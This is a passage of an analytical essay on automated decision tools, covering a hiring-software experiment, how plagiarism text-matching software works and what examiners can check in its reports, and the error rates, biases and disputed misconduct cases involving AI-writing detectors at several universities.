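Reading every application is often expensive but possible, even where an employer might argue that nobody could read them all. The ICO gives an example of a company with 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 833 hours, or a little over eight hours for each person hired. An employer might reasonably spend that long on someone it hopes to keep for years. Employers can also object that people who read the applications will make mistakes too.

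Human error is a harder problem. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview for a software engineering job based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew how well each applicant had scored. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

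He randomly assigned recruiters to work without software or with software that was right about 75, 85 or almost 100 per cent of the time. He told them how accurate it was and let them practise with feedback. The table's estimates cover the 32 applications after the practice and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Software's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
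|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 72 per cent | 20 seconds |
| 75 per cent | 53 per cent | 75 per cent | 30 seconds |
| 85 per cent | 74 per cent | 74 per cent | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100 per cent | 85 per cent | 85 per cent | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua argues that good software can make recruiters "fall asleep", so an employer may get better decisions by giving them worse software. Recruiters with the 75 per cent software spent much longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent software. Their decisions were also slightly more accurate, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The advantage looked clearer on a ten-point scale that took account of recruiters' confidence, but was still only borderline significant.

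The figures also fit an explanation other than inattention. A recruiter who paid no attention and accepted every recommendation from the 85 per cent software would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Recruiters actually overrode about 26 recommendations in every 100 and got roughly 74 answers right. Losing 11 right answers this way means that about eight overrides fixed an error and 18 created one. With the 75 per cent software, recruiters overrode about 47 in 100 and fixed about as many errors as they created.

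The worse software may have made recruiters work harder, but they would have been most accurate if they had always followed the better software. Dell'Acqua says that experienced recruiters did worse with the perfect software because they were more likely to rely on their own judgement. The experiment favoured the software, though, because recruiters had little information about each candidate and only maths counted. A recruiter who understands the job may learn more from a full CV.

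All these recruiters saw every application, including those the software would have rejected, so the experiment gives some idea of what full reading might achieve. If a recruiter without software read all 1,000 applications in the earlier example and was right about 72 per cent of both the suitable and the unsuitable people, she would find 72 of the 100 suitable applicants, compared with the 30 in the software's top 50. But she would also pick about 250 unsuitable ones, and someone would have to sort them out at the next stage. That gives employers good reason to dislike full reading, even though it gives many more suitable people a chance.

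This is a fair defence of ranking applications, but employers should still find out whom the ranking leaves out, which takes far less reading than reviewing every application.

### What a sample would settle

An employer could estimate how many suitable people are ranked below the cutoff by reading a random sample of low-ranked applications for each job. Fifty applications from one vacancy would give only a rough estimate, but 50 from each of 20 similar vacancies would give a much more precise one. If an average of 70 suitable people per vacancy were below the cutoff, the estimate from all 20 would probably fall between about 55 and 86.

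The recruiter's mistakes could make this estimate much too high, because suitable people are rare in the sample. If she is right 72 per cent of the time, she will pick about three of the four suitable people and 13 of the 46 unsuitable ones. The employer would then conclude that the ranking had missed almost 300 suitable applicants instead of 70. To avoid this, it should give the people she picks the same interview or skills test as everyone on the shortlist, without telling the interviewers which group each person came from. It should also test some of the people she rejects, because she will miss some suitable ones too.

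If few people in the sample passed, and they were no more likely to be women, older or from a minority than those on the shortlist, the employer would have good grounds to keep its cut-off. If many passed, it could read further down the ranking or choose at random among applicants with close scores. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) suggests that employers consider reviewing their tools for bias every month. Those reviews also need the results from the sample, because a review of the shortlist alone would miss applicants who were wrongly rejected.

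Employers could also publish, for each job, how many people applied, how many files staff opened, and how many applicants from each group went forward. The number of files opened would show how many were read at most, since staff may open a file without reading it. Telling applicants whether anyone had opened their file would help them decide whether to ask for a review.

Only vendors have the records that would show which applicants are rejected by many employers. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to consider using their powers to obtain these records, and legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as EU law does for the largest online platforms. They got their data because pymetrics agreed to share it, and they worry that the results will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

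## What an examiner can check in a text-matching report

A text-matching report highlights each passage that matches another text and usually identifies the source, so an examiner, who may be a marker, a thesis supervisor or a member of a misconduct panel, can compare the two. A recruiter who doubts a low rank often can't see what produced it. Wrong flags should therefore be easier to correct in plagiarism detection than in lending or hiring, provided the examiner reads beyond the percentage at the top of the report. The report doesn't help her with copying that the software failed to match.

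### How the software finds a match

Comparing an essay word by word with billions of web pages would take too long, so matching software compares short codes called fingerprints. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe a method that MOSS, a service for detecting copied programming assignments, has used for years. Turnitin and its competitors may do it differently in detail. The method has five steps:

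1. The software removes spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. It splits the text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length.
3. It converts each sequence into a number, called a hash. Identical sequences always get the same hash, and different ones almost never do.
4. It moves a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest one in each window as a fingerprint, along with its position.
5. It looks up the fingerprints in a database that lists where each one occurs in other texts.

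The software keeps the smallest hash in each window of hashes. With windows of 100, it keeps only about 2 per cent of all hashes. It can still find copies because two copies of a long enough passage contain the same window, so it keeps the same hash from both. Keeping every fiftieth hash would save as much space, but one extra letter at the start of an essay would shift all the positions and hide the copying.

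Suppose a source contains the sentence "The bank refused the loan because her income was too low." A student writes "In the end the bank refused the loan because her pay was too low." Schleimer and colleagues use sequences of characters, but three-word sequences are easier to follow. With invented hashes, the two sentences become:

- Source: 52, 17, 83, 34, 61, 29, 90, 46, 75
- Student: 68, 41, 95, 52, 17, 83, 34, 61, 22, 57, 12, 75

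The source's first window of four hashes is 52, 17, 83 and 34, so the software keeps 17, the smallest. Repeating this for each window gives the fingerprints 17 and 29 for the source, and 41, 17, 22 and 12 for the student. Both sets include 17, the hash of "bank refused the". The software can then compare the words on either side and find a seven-word match, "the bank refused the loan because her".

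Both sentences also end with "was too low" (75), but the software misses this because 75 isn't the smallest hash in any window. If *k* is the length of a sequence and *w* the number of hashes in a window, the method always finds shared passages at least *w* + *k* − 1 long (six words here). It may miss shorter matches, and it ignores anything shorter than *k*. Developers therefore try to choose a *k* just long enough to exclude common phrases.

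Crossref's *Understanding your Similarity Report*, a guide for journals that use Turnitin's iThenticate software, explains how to calculate the similarity index: divide the number of matching words by the total number of words. The student's sentence has 14 words, so its index is

7/14 = 50 per cent.

If the software had also counted "was too low", the index would have been 10/14, or 71 per cent, for exactly the same copying.

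### Why the index doesn't measure plagiarism

Suppose two students each submit 2,000 words. The first student's essay has an index of 30 per cent, but all 600 matching words are in properly referenced quotations and the bibliography, so the student has not plagiarised. The second student has plagiarised, although the index is only 5 per cent, because the 100 matching words form a paragraph taken from a website without acknowledgement.

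An examiner can set the software to exclude quotations and references, which would bring the first index close to zero. But the software doesn't always recognise them, according to *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts* (Higgins, Lin and Evans, 2016).

The index also doesn't show how the matches are distributed. An index of 9 per cent could come from one long passage or, as in an example from the University of Reading, from several matches of 1 to 3 per cent each. Small matches are often harmless. When a microbiology publisher tried iThenticate on ten articles it had accepted, most matches were affiliations, funding statements or standard phrases, according to *Converting Access Microbiology to an open research platform*.

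A low index isn't reassuring either. Charles Sturt University's *Red Flags for Markers* (2024) lists both high similarity scores and low ones, "such as <25%", as warning signs. Both warnings are reasonable, but together they cover nearly every essay, so a marker who follows them still has to read the report.

### Copying that doesn't match

In the largest comparison of these systems, *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020), Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues tested 15 systems in eight languages between November 2018 and November 2019. They prepared documents that copied known sources by pasting, replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing by hand or translating. They scored each system from 0, if it found at most a sentence of the copying, to 5, if it found nearly all of it. The table shows the results for Turnitin and for Urkund, which did best on pasted text.

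| Method of copying | Turnitin, Wikipedia only | Turnitin, all sources | Urkund, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Synonyms | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrase | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Translation | – | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The systems scored much lower on pasted text across all sources than on text pasted from Wikipedia alone, mainly because software can't match a source that isn't in its database. Only one of the 15 systems found a Czech student thesis that was freely available online, and none found a paper in a Slovak open-access journal. The researchers left out subscription-only sources because Turnitin had exclusive access to publishers' databases, so the test may understate how well Turnitin finds copying from journals.

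The systems missed nearly all the translated text, and most of what they did match was in the references. Several matching references may therefore be a clue that a student has translated someone else's work, although references also match when two honest authors cite the same book in the same style. An examiner who excludes the bibliography to get a fairer similarity index also removes this clue.

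Foltýnek and colleagues planned to repeat the test after three years, but they don't appear to have published a second round. Several vendors told them that newer versions had fixed some of the problems. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) set out to extend their work to French and Arabic and to some newer tools.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis, reports a narrower test using programs that reword text automatically. Turnitin matched an average of 31 per cent of the text reworded by SpinBot, and 50 or 74 per cent of the text reworded by SpinnerChief, depending on the version. These percentages would attract attention if a student had reworded a whole essay, but if she had put only 300 words of a 3,000-word essay through SpinBot and written the rest herself, the matches would come to about 93 words, or 3 per cent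 of the essay. Turnitin also did not report high percentages for paragraphs copied unaltered from theses, apparently because its database contained too few theses.

### Reading the matches

An examiner can start with the longest match and open its source. She can check whether the student used quotation marks and cited the source. If the student reworded the passage, she can check whether the new wording is different enough. She should also check that the source is older than the essay. If the passage is a definition or a standard description of a method, there may be few other ways to write it. Higgins and colleagues excluded such sentences under the heading "How else would you say that?"

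Several small matches may also be parts of a single passage. Many websites republish Wikipedia articles, so the report can split a passage from one article into fragments matched to different sites. Foltýnek and colleagues want vendors to replace the single percentage with measures such as the number of matches and the length of the longest one, which would at least direct the examiner to the passages most worth reading.

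The report contains little evidence about intent. A student who changes "income" to "pay" in a copied sentence may be disguising the copying, or may have taken careless notes and forgotten which words were hers. Her drafts and earlier work can help an examiner judge which is more likely, as they can with an AI-writing score. Turnitin also advises instructors to consider how well the student understands academic integrity.

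Later reviewers may see less evidence than the first examiner did. Only four of the 15 systems that Foltýnek and colleagues tested could show the essay and the source side by side on screen, and only Urkund could do so in a downloaded report. A panel member with a printout but no access to the system may see only highlighted text and a label such as "Internet source". Unless the first examiner has attached the source, the panel has to trust her reading of it.

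An examiner can also look for copying that the report missed, but she has to notice it herself. Ulster University's *A Tutors guide to plagiarism* suggests looking for sudden changes in vocabulary, spelling, font or referencing style. These signs may justify searching for a source, but they are much weaker evidence than a matching passage.

### Thesis supervisors in Poland

Polish law requires universities to check written theses in the Uniform Anti-plagiarism System (JSA) before the final examination, according to the West Pomeranian University of Technology's *Uniform Anti-Plagiarism System*. JSA compares each thesis with a national collection of theses and an index of the Polish internet, according to SGH Warsaw School of Economics' *The Single Anti-Plagiarism System (JSA)*. One of the people behind JSA told Sztuczna Inteligencja that changes in word order don't affect it. It treats "automobile"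 and "car" as the same word, but not "adore" and "love", because looser matching would link words with different meanings.

The supervisor must then act on the report. Under the rules of PSW (2025), a university in Kwidzyn, she receives an email when the analysis is ready and must approve it before the thesis can go to the dean's office. The University of Economics in Katowice's *Procedure for assessing the authorship of final dissertations* lets her exclude passages whose similarity she considers insufficient or justified. She can then approve the thesis, but she must investigate if the similarity percentage exceeds a threshold. Under Gdańsk Tech's *Anti-plagiarism verification procedure for the student*, she gives final approval only after she and a second reader have both assessed the thesis favourably.

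This arrangement has some strengths. The supervisor knows the subject and has probably read earlier drafts, and at Katowice exceeding the threshold leads to an investigation, not a verdict. But a translated chapter may produce a low percentage, and the rule gives her no reason to look further. She may also want her student to graduate. If excluding passages lowers the percentage, she could bring a thesis under the threshold without overriding anything, much as loan officers have altered an application until the score passed. The procedures set out what supervisors should do, but they aren't evidence of how carefully they do it.

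### What a cut-off misses

Crossref tells journals not to reject manuscripts automatically above a set score, and Turnitin advises teachers to set a range instead of a single cut-off. But Higgins and colleagues cite evidence that some journals reject manuscripts above a certain percentage, and Foltýnek and colleagues complain that institutions misuse the score to make decisions.

Published policies rarely mention a figure, so it is hard to tell how common this is. Goldberg, Snijdewind and colleagues (2025), in *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?*, found that 224 of 241 cancer journals mentioned plagiarism on their own or their publisher's website, but only one stated how much copied text would lead to further review. The others may leave the decision to their editors, or they may have a cut-off they don't want authors to know.

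Higgins and colleagues measured what a cut-off would do at *Genetics in Medicine*, a medical journal. One of them read the iThenticate reports for 399 manuscripts submitted in 2013 and 2014. She counted a manuscript as plagiarised if at least 80 per cent of the words in even one sentence came from a published paper. She ignored the methods section and unavoidable wording. By this strict standard, 66 of the manuscripts were plagiarised.

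| Journal flags manuscripts scoring above | Plagiarised manuscripts flagged (of 66) | Other manuscripts flagged (of 333) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 66 | 222 |
| 15 per cent | 56 | 65 |
| 25 per cent | 31 | 11 |

The researchers found that a 15 per cent cut-off best balanced the two kinds of error. Yet more than half of the manuscripts above it were not plagiarised, so rejecting every manuscript above it automatically would have been unfair to 65 sets of authors. If editors had used the cut-off only to decide which reports to read, they could have cleared those authors but would still have missed the ten plagiarised manuscripts below it.

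The real number of misses could be higher, because the assessor looked for plagiarism only in passages that iThenticate had highlighted. A manuscript translated from another language could have counted as clean.

She took an average of about six minutes to read the report on a plagiarised manuscript and one minute for any other, or roughly 12 hours for all 399. At those rates, skipping every report at or below 15 per cent would have saved about five and a half hours, which seems too little to justify a journal missing ten cases. A marker with 120 essays to return is under more pressure to skip reports, because reading them all at the same pace would take more than three and a half hours on top of the marking.

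The study can't show how well examiners agree, because only one person judged the manuscripts. The manuscripts' publication histories suggest that editors' standards vary. *Genetics in Medicine* had already published nine of the 66 after a less systematic check. Its editors had noticed the overlap in four and asked the authors to rewrite parts of the text, but they published three others with a paragraph similar to earlier papers. Other journals published another 37, 34 of them with almost the same text. Editors at those journals may have seen the overlap and accepted it, or they may never have checked.

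An examiner can check a highlighted passage against its source, and someone else can check her conclusion. This is a strong reason to rely on visible sources when somebody reads the report. Under a rule that clears every essay with less than 15 per cent matching text, nobody makes these checks for most essays.

Such rules can also affect how students write. Goddiksen, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *The dark side of text-matching software*, surveyed 3,424 students in seven European countries. Among the undergraduates, 55 per cent had worried that an automatic check would lead to an accusation even though they hadn't plagiarised on purpose. Typically only 2 or 3 per cent of invited undergraduates replied, and worried students may have been more likely to. In interviews, some students said that anxiety about being caught led them to cite sources in ways they thought were worse. A student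 who rewords a sentence she ought to quote may lower her similarity index, but her reader can no longer see the source's exact words.

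## What an examiner can check in an AI-writing score

An AI-writing report shows a percentage and highlighted passages, as a text-matching report does, but its highlights don't lead to a source, because a language model composes new sentences each time someone uses it. An examiner who doubts the score can see which sentences the software highlighted but has nothing to compare them with. She has to look for evidence beyond the wording, such as drafts, and most complaints about these scores concern whether a university looked for such evidence properly.

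### From sentences to a percentage

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be more predictable than a person's. Developers train a detector to tell the two apart using examples of each. Turnitin says its current detector relies on many patterns learned from examples and doesn't directly measure predictability or any other single feature. The company accepts that it can't always explain a particular result in simple terms.

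The earlier version, described in Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, cut an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words so that it could score each sentence in context. Turnitin changed the design for English essays in October 2026, mainly to find the points where human writing gives way to AI writing more accurately. The software now works in four steps:

1. It leaves out headings, lists, references, tables and anything else that isn't ordinary prose.
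2. It gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking account of the surrounding text.
3. It labels a sentence "AI" if the score is above a threshold.
4. It divides the number of AI sentences by the number it assessed.

Suppose an essay has 100 sentences, and the software excludes 20 of them because they are in lists and references. If 24 of the other 80 are above the threshold, the essay's score is 24/80, or 30 per cent. A sentence just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it, so an essay can score 100 per cent even though many of its sentences may be only just above the threshold.

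Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a score from 1 to 19 per cent, because false positives are more common in that range. In the example, an essay with 15 sentences flagged as AI-written would get an asterisk and one with 16 would get a score of 20 per cent, so a single sentence can determine whether the marker sees a score.

She can also check whether the highlighted text is repetitive or varies little in structure, which Turnitin lists as possible causes of a false positive. She can ask whether the student used the writing assistant Grammarly. Turnitin says that its detector mostly ignores Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections but will probably flag text from its generative features. She should save the report, because resubmitting the essay to a later version of the detector may produce a different score. Students can't open the report themselves, but staff can send them a copy.

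### How often the detector is wrong

Turnitin says it keeps the false positive rate for whole documents below 1 per cent. It tests each new model on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. To keep false positives low, it accepts that it will miss some AI text, so an essay that scores 50 per cent might be 65 per cent AI-written. It warns universities that a score shouldn't be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, advises instructors to give students the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

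Turnitin has also published error rates for single sentences, which are easy to confuse with the rate for documents. They do not measure the share of honest students whom the software flags. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* reported a sentence-level rate of about 4 per cent in 2023. A Turnitin white paper from August of that year, which the University of Melbourne summarises, put it at 0.2 per cent. The higher figure may reflect essays that mix human and AI writing, since 54 per cent of the wrongly labelled sentences were next to real AI text.

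Independent tests are much smaller than Turnitin's own. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes one by Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company. He ran 81 essays through Turnitin, some written by people, some by chatbots and some by both. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. But it often overestimated the AI share of essays that were 15 to 40 per cent AI-written, and consistently underestimated it for those that were 70 to 100 per cent AI-written. A student who used a chatbot for a few paragraphs could therefore seem to have used it more than she did.

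The test produced no false positives, which is encouraging, but it was too small to confirm Turnitin's figure. Even if people had written all 81 essays, a detector with a false positive rate of 3 per cent would have had about an 8 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

Other detectors may be more or less accurate than Turnitin's. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and a free one on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while the free one did much worse. The worst detector's results therefore don't show how accurate the others are, and a university may not have bought the best one.

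Students can also edit AI text to avoid detection. In tests that Perkins and colleagues published in 2024, Turnitin's accuracy on AI text fell from 50 per cent to 7.9 per cent after simple changes such as added spelling mistakes, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). Turnitin has since trained its detector on text from paraphrasing tools, so those figures may be out of date. But the students a detector catches are still likely to be the less careful ones.

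### Writers whose first language isn't English

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of these essays, but almost none of a set by American schoolchildren. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. When the researchers rewrote the 91 essays with a wider vocabulary, the error rate fell to about 12 per cent, which suggests that the detectors were flagging plain and regular wording.

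Turnitin's detector wasn't one of the seven, and detectors have changed a great deal since. A newer study, *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that such bias is avoidable. Its detectors, built for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of timed essay, and coursework varies far more.

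Turnitin says it included second-language writers in its training data, which is a sensible precaution, but a university needs to know the error rate for those students. The 61 per cent figure shouldn't be quoted as Turnitin's current error rate. A low average error rate doesn't show that the rate is low for every group.

### What a flag means among 10,000 essays

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the students it flags, because honest essays may greatly outnumber the others. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays and used AI to write 1,000 of them. If the detector catches 85 per cent of these, close to the 84.2 per cent that Turnitin measured in 2023, it flags 850 correctly. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 honest essays. The share of flags that are wrong is

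90 / (850 + 90) = 9.6 per cent.

The table shows how this changes with the base rate, meaning the share of essays written with AI, and with the false positive rate.

| Essays written with AI | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 850 | 90 | about 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4 per cent | 850 | 360 | about 30 per cent |
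| 2 per cent | 1 per cent | 170 | 98 | about 37 per cent |

Mount Royal University cites a similar calculation by Bassett and colleagues (2026), who assume that a detector flags 90 per cent of AI-written essays and 1 per cent of human-written ones. The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written then ranges from below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent, depending on how many students use AI. Mount Royal concludes that a university can't know what a score means, because it can't measure how many of its students use AI.

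This is a little too pessimistic. The chance falls below 50 per cent only if students used AI for fewer than about one essay in 90. A university can also check the number of flags. If the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the detector should wrongly flag at most about 100 of 10,000 essays, however many were written with AI. If it flagged 940 of them, the university could expect no more than about 11 per cent of the flags to be wrong. If it flagged 268, the limit would be about 37 per cent. In the detector's first six weeks, just under a tenth of all submissions scored 20 per cent or more. The larger uncertainty is whether the 1 per cent figure holds for a particular university's students.

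False positives also add up over a degree. If a student submits 24 honest essays and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, she has about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false positive. But the errors probably aren't spread evenly. A student whose style resembles AI writing may get several wrong flags while most students get none, so a second flag is weaker evidence against a student than it seems.

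Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct. The student may have used AI in a way that her course allowed.

### Why rereading adds little

A marker who sees a high score will probably reread the essay. She may find tidy paragraphs, formal vocabulary and little personality, and take them as confirmation. But the score is already based on that wording, so rereading can seem to confirm it even when the cause is an honest student's plain, regular style.

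The last row of the table has 170 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. A marker might find the prose formulaic in 80 per cent of the AI-written essays, and also in 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged ones, because the software flagged them for their style. She would be left with 136 AI-written essays and 78 honest ones. She would feel surer, but the share of wrong accusations would still be 37 per cent.

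Suppose she instead asks every flagged student for drafts, and 80 per cent of those who used AI can't produce convincing ones, compared with 10 per cent of the honest students. She now suspects 136 AI-written essays and about 10 honest ones, so only 7 per cent of her suspicions are wrong. Drafts help because keeping them has little to do with how predictably a student writes. If 30 per cent of the honest students had thrown their drafts away, 18 per cent of her suspicions would be wrong. These percentages are invented, but a university could measure the real ones.

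A file's version history can be stronger evidence than a set of drafts because it shows when the text appeared. A history that shows an essay growing over two weeks, with deletions and revisions, is hard to fake. A student who pasted in 2,000 words at once may have copied them from a chatbot or written them in another program.

In an oral examination, the examiner can ask why the student chose an argument or what a source says. Good answers show that the student understands the essay, though she could have learned it after a chatbot wrote it. Poor answers may only mean that she has forgotten details of an essay she wrote four months ago. References to works that don't exist are the closest equivalent to a matching source text in a plagiarism case, because anyone can check them. But a student can also get a reference wrong without using a chatbot.

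### Can people recognise AI writing?

Most markers seem poor at spotting AI text when they aren't looking for it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to online psychology exams at the University of Reading. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94 per cent of the answers.

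A detector helped in another experiment, but less than it could have. For *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Content in Higher Education* (2023), Perkins and colleagues mixed 22 AI-written assignments with real students' work. Turnitin found some AI text in 20 of the 22. The markers could see its results but reported only 12 for possible misconduct. They may have been properly cautious, since a score isn't proof. The figures cover only AI-written work, so they don't show how often the detector would have led markers to report an honest student.

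Some people are very good at recognizing AI-generated text by reading it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles to people who often wrote with chatbots. The majority view of five such readers was wrong about only one article. Rereading can therefore help if the examiner has this skill. However, these readers judged non-fiction articles, not students' essays, and a university can rarely assign five experts to one assignment.

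An institution could at least test its markers on essays of known origin before relying on their judgement, and have them read each essay before they see its score. Mount Royal warns that an instructor who has already seen a high AI score is more likely to treat ordinary academic prose as a sign of AI.

### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA expects the university to bear the burden of proving misconduct. According to its *Casework note*, a university should share all relevant evidence with the student, including any detector report, and should consider whether the student's first language or a disability might explain their writing style. If the university holds a viva, it should ask how the student prepared the work as well as what they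 know.

The case summaries published as OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* include five from July 2025 about students accused of using AI. (A sixth concerned a student who thought a marker had used AI to write feedback.)

| Student | Main evidence | Problem with the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report, and a comparison with earlier essays | The panel didn't properly consider the student's planning notes or share all the comparison essays | OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then cleared the student |
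| International student who used Grammarly | Turnitin report and a viva | The university withheld its evidence before the viva, then relied on the viva alone | OIA upheld the complaint |
| International student who had outside help | Turnitin report and a viva | The panel misreported the student's answers and didn't consider drafts | OIA partly upheld the complaint |
| Postgraduate | Turnitin report and false references | The university didn't explain why it rejected earlier drafts and the student's list of real sources | OIA recorded a settlement, with a fresh hearing |
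| Dissertation student | The student's admission in a viva, and draft notes | None | OIA rejected the complaint |

All four universities with faulty decisions had looked for evidence beyond the score, as Turnitin advises, but handled it badly. In the third case, the student said in the viva that they had used Google to find synonyms, but the panel recorded an admission that they had used AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA could see the mistake because the university had a full transcript.

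The first case also shows that detection software can wrongly flag the same person more than once. It had already flagged another of that student's essays, and the university had accepted that the student hadn't used AI.

The OIA reviews whether a university reached its decision fairly and doesn't decide who wrote the essay. It chose these cases for what universities could learn from them, so they don't show how often panels make mistakes. The OIA's *Annual Report 2025* records 4,234 complaints, of which 5 per cent, or about 210, concerned academic discipline of all kinds. This small number doesn't show that mistakes are rare, because a student who receives only a warning or a workshop has little reason to take a complaint to the OIA.

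### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff in its *Turnitin Enhanced Similarity Report* that its integrity team would dismiss any case without signs of AI use beyond the detector's report. But in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, written for the broadcaster ABC, Bergin (2025) cited emails and documents suggesting that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

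One student, whose essay had an AI-writing score of 84 per cent, asked for more evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which the university says it no longer does. The university took six months to clear a nursing student, whose transcript showed "results withheld" while she applied for jobs.

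The internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case where the score was the only evidence.

Both accounts could be partly true. A rule that applies when the integrity team reviews a case doesn't protect a student who has already received an accusation and spent weeks collecting notes. It can protect her only if someone applies it before the university contacts her.

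The quarter of referrals that Australian Catholic University (ACU) dismissed isn't a false positive rate, because it includes cases that had nothing to do with AI, and some of the students may have cheated without leaving enough evidence. Some of the students ACU found guilty may also have been innocent. ACU turned off the AI score on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, according to its *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025).

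### The Adelphi ruling

In January 2026 a judge of New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court, annulled a misconduct finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi, a private university on Long Island. The ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), describes the case in some detail.

Newby submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from a university support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI-writing score of 100 per cent. His professor gave it zero and reported him, writing that Newby denied using AI to write it but said he had used Grammarly. Newby sent the university's integrity officer a written denial and results from two other detectors, which both gave the essay a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. The officer found a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

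The next day the professor emailed Newby. He had expected the officer's team to examine the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

Judge Randy Sue Marber held that the email undermined the accusation, which left the finding without a rational basis. She also found that Adelphi had broken its own rules. It hadn't given Newby the chance to have an adviser, it hadn't considered his detector results, and it had let the officer who made the decision hear the appeal against it. She ordered the university to clear his record.

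In New York, a court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted rationally and substantially followed its own rules. The judge therefore did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is reliable or whether the other two detectors were right. Somebody should still have asked why the three detectors gave the same essay scores of 100, 0 and 0 per cent.

The case also shows how several people can make a decision without a real review. The professor thought the integrity office would investigate, and the office accepted the professor's report, yet both could say that a person had made the decision.

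### Melbourne and Mount Royal

The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector as one input, but forbids staff from making an allegation based on the score alone. It argues that much of the criticism applies to poor free detectors, or wrongly assumes that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. In the university's view, a score is a reason to look for other evidence, and that search protects honest students.

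That protection depends on what counts as other evidence. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in Melbourne's student newspaper, *Farrago*, describes a student who faced an allegation based on a score above 50 per cent and inconsistent referencing. The hearing came four months after the essay, lasted about five minutes and included one question. The university dropped the case a week later. Inconsistent referencing is so common among honest students that it adds almost no evidence beyond the score, but it can still satisfy a rule that requires a second piece of evidence.

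Time is another problem. An anonymous tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation takes about two hours. Investigating the 940 flags in the first example would therefore take about 1,880 hours. The student union's advocacy service said that matters had improved since staff training and policy reforms in 2025.

A working group at Mount Royal University in Calgary takes the opposite position. In August 2026 it advised staff not to use AI detectors in misconduct cases, and it is recommending that the university turn off Turnitin's detector. The group argues that a score can't support punishment, because the university must show that misconduct is more likely than not, and neither the instructor nor the student can check what the score is based on. It adds that routine detection makes teachers suspicious and students defensive.

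The claim about probability is stronger than the arithmetic allows. In the first row of the table, about 90 per cent of flagged essays are AI-written, which is well above "more likely than not". But a university that thinks a false finding is ten times as bad as a missed one would need more than ten in eleven of its findings (about 91 per cent) to be right, and the flags alone would fall just short even with Turnitin's own error rate. The group's point about checking is more convincing, because a panel can't reasonably rely on an average error rate when it can't tell whether this student was wrongly flagged.

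Mount Royal accepts that a score can at best open an inquiry, and Melbourne agrees that it can't settle one, but they disagree about whether staff will treat a score that way. Washington State University had the same kind of rule as Melbourne. According to Mount Royal, Washington State's review board dismissed a third of its AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because the detector was the only evidence. The rule hadn't stopped staff from sending those cases to the board. Washington State cancelled its use of the detector in February 2026.

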